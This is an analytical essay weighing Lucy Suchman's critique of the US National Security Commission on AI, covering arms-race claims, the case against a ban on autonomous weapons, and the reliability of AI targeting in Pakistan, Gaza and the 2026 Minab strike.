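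A gap of a few months is some evidence against the Commission's claim about first-mover advantages. American companies moved first with large language models, but Chinese companies have stayed close behind. A short lead could become more valuable, though, as AI does more of the research that produces the next model. Benchmark scores also do not measure whose armed forces use AI better.

Suchman's account of race talk as self-serving doesn't easily explain the events of September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These men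 run companies that profit from investment in AI, yet they say they would accept a slower pace if their rivals had to as well, as one would expect in an assurance game. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", so calls for restraint can also be suspected of self-interest. Support from the heads of American companies also doesn't show whether the Chinese government would hold back.

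### The case against a ban on autonomous weapons

The Commission gave a whole chapter to autonomous weapons, so "unexamined" is the wrong complaint about the sixth premise. The commissioners didn't call every such weapon inevitable either. They noted that American weapons have had autonomous functions for more than eight decades, and they left room to regulate specific types in future if other states could verify compliance. They made three objections to a global ban:

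- States had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. It might be impossible to find one that was clear "while not overly constraining existing U.S. military capabilities".
- Nobody could verify compliance. To prove that a weapon was not autonomous, a state would have to let foreign inspectors read its code at short notice.
- Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey the law.

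The objection about definitions is the weakest. The commissioners themselves praised a 2012 Pentagon directive for its "important definitions" of autonomous weapons. Part of their difficulty was that a clear definition might cover weapons the United States already had. That is an objection to being bound. Negotiators can also agree on a definition during the talks. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that by September 2026 more than 70 states supported using a UN expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations.

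Verification is a much more serious problem. A drone that needs a human operator today might select its own targets after a software update, without looking any different. The objection about trust is serious too, but the commissioners' advice would have helped make it true. They observed that no ally with a mutual defence agreement had publicly supported a ban, and then recommended that the United States warn its allies that joining one could make it harder to fight together.

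### Why trust a promise about nuclear weapons?

In the same chapter, the commissioners said they wanted the United States, Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They admitted that nobody could verify this promise, but thought it could still be stabilising. They called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but they described an assurance game, because a country that is confident its rivals aren't automating their nuclear launches has less reason to automate its own.

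If an unverifiable promise not to let machines launch nuclear weapons can help, why not a similar promise about other autonomous weapons? The best defence of the Commission is that countries would be less tempted to break the nuclear promise. A country gains little by letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons while its rivals don't, and it risks starting a nuclear war by mistake. A country that cheated with autonomous drones might win a battle. The nuclear promise would also have required no change from the United States, which already reserved the decision for the president, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would have required it to give up weapons.

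This distinction justifies treating the nuclear promise and a ban on autonomous weapons differently, but it doesn't justify everything the commissioners said about them. They wanted the United States to mount an international pressure campaign if Russia and China refused the nuclear promise. Yet they argued against a ban on autonomous weapons on the grounds that it would not put political pressure on the states most likely to misuse them. They didn't explain why refusing would embarrass a state in one case but not the other. The distinction also suggests that unverifiable limits might work for any autonomous weapon that offers little advantage or frightens its owners, a possibility the commissioners didn't explore.

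They doubted that China would commit to keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, writing that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to do so. This proved too pessimistic when President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep that control.

### From Geneva to the Autonomous Warfare Command

Suchman told Hendrix that autonomous weapons are "matters of political will", and that about 30 countries supported a ban. Support for some kind of international control has since become much broader. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

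The next month, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN discussions take place, met in Geneva. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention can act only if all 128 parties agree (Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left the instrument's legal status open, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). States are to develop the new rules within two years.

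The outcome supports Suchman's view that governments are choosing. A few governments blocked negotiations that most others wanted, and the United States was among those opposed to binding rules. The outcome also supports the Commission's doubts about Russia. The countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

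Nine days after the Geneva decision, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will unite the department's drone efforts. DefenseScoop (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, about a year before the diplomats are supposed to finish. Not every drone is an autonomous weapon, but the Commission's expectation that militaries would want more autonomy looks sound as a forecast. It is less convincing as a claim of inevitability, because Pentagon officials chose to create the command and set the date. Once the command has a staff and a budget, its commanders will probably find it harder to support a ban.

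## Can more data and money make AI targeting reliable?

An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the case for building one depends partly on how well a machine can identify whom it may lawfully attack. Suchman thinks machines are badly suited to this and that the commissioners drew the wrong lesson from AI's weaknesses. In discussing the fifth premise, she argues that AI's supporters treat its limits and vulnerabilities as reasons to spend more on it.

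That reasoning is often sound. Engineers responded to early air crashes, for example, by building better aircraft. The reasoning fails only when better engineering can't fix the fault, and Suchman says this is the case with choosing human targets.

### What the Commission promised

In its chapter on warfare, NSCAI predicted that AI would "increase accuracy of target identification and minimize collateral damage". It argued for this in its chapter on autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and soldiers often get this wrong. The commissioners cited CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, which attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification (CNA 2018). On this argument, machines that recognise targets better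 should save civilians. In the autonomous weapons chapter, however, NSCAI wrote only that AI had "the potential" to reduce such mistakes.

The commissioners' conditions were that engineers design and test the weapon properly and that a human commander or operator authorise its use. Once someone had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the machine could do the rest without approval for each step. They thought a weapon might need more frequent approval in a city, where the situation changes quickly, than under water. A human commander would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

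### Why a combatant is not like a cat

An image classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. To tell cats from dogs, for example, it finds measurable regularities in thousands of labelled pictures of each, such as how pointed the ears are, and uses them to sort new pictures. Suchman explained to Hendrix that this works because the labels are stable. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog without being able to say how, so companies can pay strangers online to label enormous numbers of pictures.

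"Combatant" and "terrorist" are not labels of this kind. In the wars Suchman has in mind, fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians. Whether a man is a combatant depends on what he has done, for whom, and whether he is still doing it, and an overhead camera may record none of that. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about the law, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers dispute how far that extends. If the people labeling the data can't settle who counts as a combatant or a terrorist, more examples just add more of their disagreements and guesses.

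This argument is strong when the targets are people but weak when they are tanks. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, Suchman mentions Ukrainian drones that identify and attack 64 types of Russian "military objects" without an operator. Identifying a tank doesn't require knowing what its crew intends, so it is much closer to telling cats from dogs. In a war with China, many targets would be ships, aircraft and missile launchers. But the commissioners didn't limit their claim to such targets, and the Afghan evidence they relied on was about people.

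In a 2017 speech that Suchman quotes in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Schmidt himself said that algorithms needed millions of examples and that AI was much harder to apply to terrorism than to traffic because "terrorism is very rare". Newer models can learn from fewer labelled examples, but even an accurate system, however it is trained, will raise mostly false alarms if what it is meant to detect is rare enough.

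### Hitting a target and choosing it

In the same article, Suchman distinguishes two things that officials call "precision". Strike accuracy is how reliably a weapon hits its chosen target, while identification accuracy is how reliably the person or object chosen is a lawful target. She objects that officials use evidence of strike accuracy to claim identification accuracy. In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, suggested that no earlier weapon had let Americans distinguish more effectively between al-Qaeda terrorists and innocent civilians. But a guided missile goes where somebody sends it, so it can hit its target accurately and still kill the wrong people if that person chose the target by mistake.

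Brennan had a point that a drone can watch a place for hours before anyone fires, but the people watching can still misunderstand what they see. In 2010 American forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan after a network of crews and analysts watching drone video misidentified them.

A system that its makers can truthfully advertise as 95 per cent accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags as combatants. Suppose that 100,000 people live in an area and 1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are combatants. A system classifies everyone and is right 95 per cent of the time about each group. It flags 950 of the combatants, but also 5 per cent of the 99,000 civilians, which is 4,950 people. Only about 16 per cent of the 5,900 people it flags are combatants.

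If *b* is the share of combatants in the population and *a* is the system's accuracy for both groups, the share of flagged people who are combatants is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). The result changes a great deal with both numbers:

| Combatants in population | Accuracy | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
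| 1% | 99% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 999 | 99 | 91% |
| 20% | 95% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% |

So the Commission was right that investment could help. Better models would reduce this kind of error, and so would searching only where combatants are common.

Now suppose the model reproduces its labels perfectly, but some of the labels are wrong. The analysts who prepared the training examples counted 3,000 people as combatants: the 1,000 who fight and 2,000 relatives, neighbours and shopkeepers who often phone them. The model therefore flags all 3,000, two-thirds of whom are civilians. It also gets a perfect score when the analysts test it, because they labelled the test examples in the same way. More training can't help, and the testing that the Commission relied on would miss the error unless the testers had some independent way to find out who these people were.

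Real analysts draw inferences like this in pattern-of-life analysis, which means working out who someone is from the movements, contacts and habits that surveillance picks up. Suchman told Hendrix that people may have died because such an analysis associated them with someone on a list of known threats.

### The drone strikes in Pakistan

Suchman's main evidence about identification is that only "around 2%" of the people killed in remote operations were known to be the "bad guys". Her *Algorithmic Warfare* gives the underlying figures, which cover American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, 52 (1.6 per cent) were high-value targets, 534 (16 per cent) were civilians and 190 (5.7 per cent) were children. The remaining 2,565 (76.7 per cent) appear only as "other".

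Suchman credits the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, and points readers to a visualisation of its data, Pitch Interactive's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*. The designers say they used the midpoint wherever reporters' high and low estimates of the dead differed. They took their list of high-profile targets from another organisation, the New America Foundation. A writer at Lawfare, a website on national security law, called the visualisation stunning but not altogether fair, and thought its purpose was to argue against drones.

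The "other" category may include militants as well as civilians. Pitch Interactive says these people may have been neighbours of a target or "may all be militants". An ordinary fighter would have counted as "other" even if attacking him was lawful. The Obama administration's classification does little to settle how many were militants, because it treated any able-bodied man as a combatant unless evidence showed otherwise. If none of the "others" were militants, about 2 per cent of the dead were legitimate targets, and if all of them were, the figure is 78 per cent. Suchman's number is the bottom of that range. It also combines deaths from mistaken identity with the deaths of bystanders near correctly identified militants.

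People chose all these targets before 2017, when the Pentagon began Project Maven, its programme to automate the analysis of drone video. The figures therefore can't measure how well AI identifies people, and a supporter of the Commission might cite them as evidence against human judgement. They are better evidence of how hard it would be to test a replacement. A streaming service soon learns whether a customer watched the film it recommended, but a missile strike may kill everyone who could confirm whether the target was correctly identified.

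### Error rates from real wars

Militaries publish very little about how often their AI systems are wrong. In *AI Aids the Pretense*, Suchman complains that neither the Pentagon nor its allies release what outsiders would need to assess these systems. For comparison, she cites an investigation by The Markup of a predictive policing system, which found that fewer than 1 per cent of its predictions matched reported crimes. This is a weak substitute for military data, because forecasting where a crime will happen is a different task from recognising what a camera shows.

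Project Maven began with 38 classes of object and 150,000 hand-labelled images. A week after combat trials started, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the figure from Defense One. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gives a less flattering account in her 2026 book on the project. According to a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and in one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Both figures may be right, because a system can classify most things correctly while most of its alarms are false, as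 in the invented example.

Bloomberg later reported a comparison, repeated by the Kyiv Independent, in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with Maven's accuracy falling to 30 per cent in snow. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this sort of failure brittleness, such as when a model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The Commission's remedy makes sense for this kind of failure, since more pictures of tanks in snow should help.

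The evidence on Gaza is about people and comes mostly from journalists' anonymous sources. In an essay for AI Now in January 2024, Suchman discussed Habsora ("the Gospel"), a system the Israeli army uses to generate targets. She quoted an army spokesman, Daniel Hagari, saying of the bombing that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". In her view, this replaced the claim that AI makes war more precise with a claim about productivity. But Hagari was describing a bombing campaign, and his remark doesn't show how often Habsora makes errors.

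In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that a second system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources in Israeli intelligence said that officers had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. One source added that the training examples had included civil defence workers. If the officers used an equally loose definition of a militant when they checked the sample, the true error rate was higher than 10 per cent. The army disputed the account and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

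### The school in Minab

The United States has since used Maven on a much larger scale. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that people's ability to cross-check them was eroding. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." CSIS maintains that the software speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the gains it reports are in speed and staffing, not accuracy.

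On 28 February 2026 an airstrike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A Chinese summary of American press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), says that Pentagon investigators blamed poor intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI.

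The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018 commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated entries. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, while David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

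Minab supports Suchman's distinction, because accurate weapons don't protect a school that is on a list of military sites. It doesn't support her claim that money can't fix the labels. Nobody disputed what the building was, and someone had already recorded it correctly, so connecting two databases might have saved the children.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Suchman's fifth premise describes this response, but it may be sensible here. Comparing old database entries with new photographs is tedious work that software can do well. But staff may once again assume the software has checked something it hasn't.

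### Compared with human error

The best reply to Suchman is that people are also bad at identifying targets. CNA describes cases in Afghanistan in which American forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a helicopter crew mistook a convoy of women and children for an attacking force. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties. If AI did better, more people would die if militaries refused to use it. A member of the Maven team blamed resistance at Google for the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Maven had played no part in the strike, but the team member argued that better analysis of the video would have saved them.

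The tank figures contradict another member of the team, who told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But a commander can use both, so the useful comparison is between people with the software and people without it. The most promising use may be to look for civilians instead of enemies. "Child" and "school" are far more stable labels than "terrorist", and a false alarm would delay a strike instead of killing someone. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* starts from civilian harm, analyzing how it occurred in several thousand real incidents before it discusses what AI could do about it.

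A lower error rate might not mean fewer civilian deaths. If an army makes 100 strikes and chooses the wrong target in 10 per cent of them, it makes 10 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army make 1,000 strikes, the army makes 50 mistakes. Kraus worries that Maven could likewise lead commanders to order more strikes by making targeting more efficient.

Suchman told Hendrix that strikes that violate IHL shouldn't continue just because carpet bombing would kill more people. She is right about the law, since an army can't excuse an unlawful attack by describing a worse one. But her argument doesn't help a commander who will attack anyway and has to choose between two lawful methods. The commissioners had such choices in mind when they warned that requiring human approval for every step might push commanders towards unguided weapons.

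### How the money reaches universities

The Commission wanted to raise non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year, but the Pentagon was already a major funder of academic AI. To find out what the Pentagon was asking for, Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 federal calls for research proposals and narrowed them to 7,187 Pentagon documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the documents, sort them by topic and follow the same programmes from year to year, then read selected calls closely.

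They found a pattern that they call "one small problem". Officials praise a technique, admit that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offer money to make it work. In a 2021 funding call, for example, officials praised the "dramatic success" at chess and Go of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Here the Pentagon states the fifth premise in its own words. Most research funding also works this way, because funders pay scientists to work on unsolved problems.

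The same documents contain a counterexample, in which the Pentagon's funders treated a limitation as a reason to hold back. In 2017 and 2018, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and several calls ruled it out altogether. By about 2020 they had changed their minds, and one call cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads, although such cars were still in limited trials. Deep learning has improved so much since then that the officials' change of mind looks reasonable, though the evidence they gave for it was poor.

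Widder and colleagues are most concerned with how the label "basic research" helps academics. In a 2024 call for a fellowship, the Pentagon asked in bold type for "blue sky" work with no particular application in mind, but also required it to serve long-term national security needs. Researchers can tell themselves that such work is remote from killing, while they improve their chances of a grant by explaining its military value. Refusing the money is costly at a place like Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon. Academics also influence the Pentagon, since officials add new techniques to their calls soon after academics make them fashionable. Widder and colleagues call this two-way influence "mutual enlistment". Their evidence shows what officials hoped to buy, but not what they funded or how much it changed anyone's research.

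The problem of labels also comes up in one of the calls. In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for a camera that could predict what people would do next. In its example, a boy carrying an object walks up to a soldier, and the camera predicts that the boy will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real war the soldier might shoot the boy.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Army War College, also worry that military programmes are absorbing civilian researchers. But they want AI researchers to engage more closely with the armed forces, because regulators need people who understand how the models fail. Suchman and her co-authors would rather the money went to diplomacy. One of them, Sireesh Gururaja, acknowledges in their paper that the military partly funds his work, though not this study.
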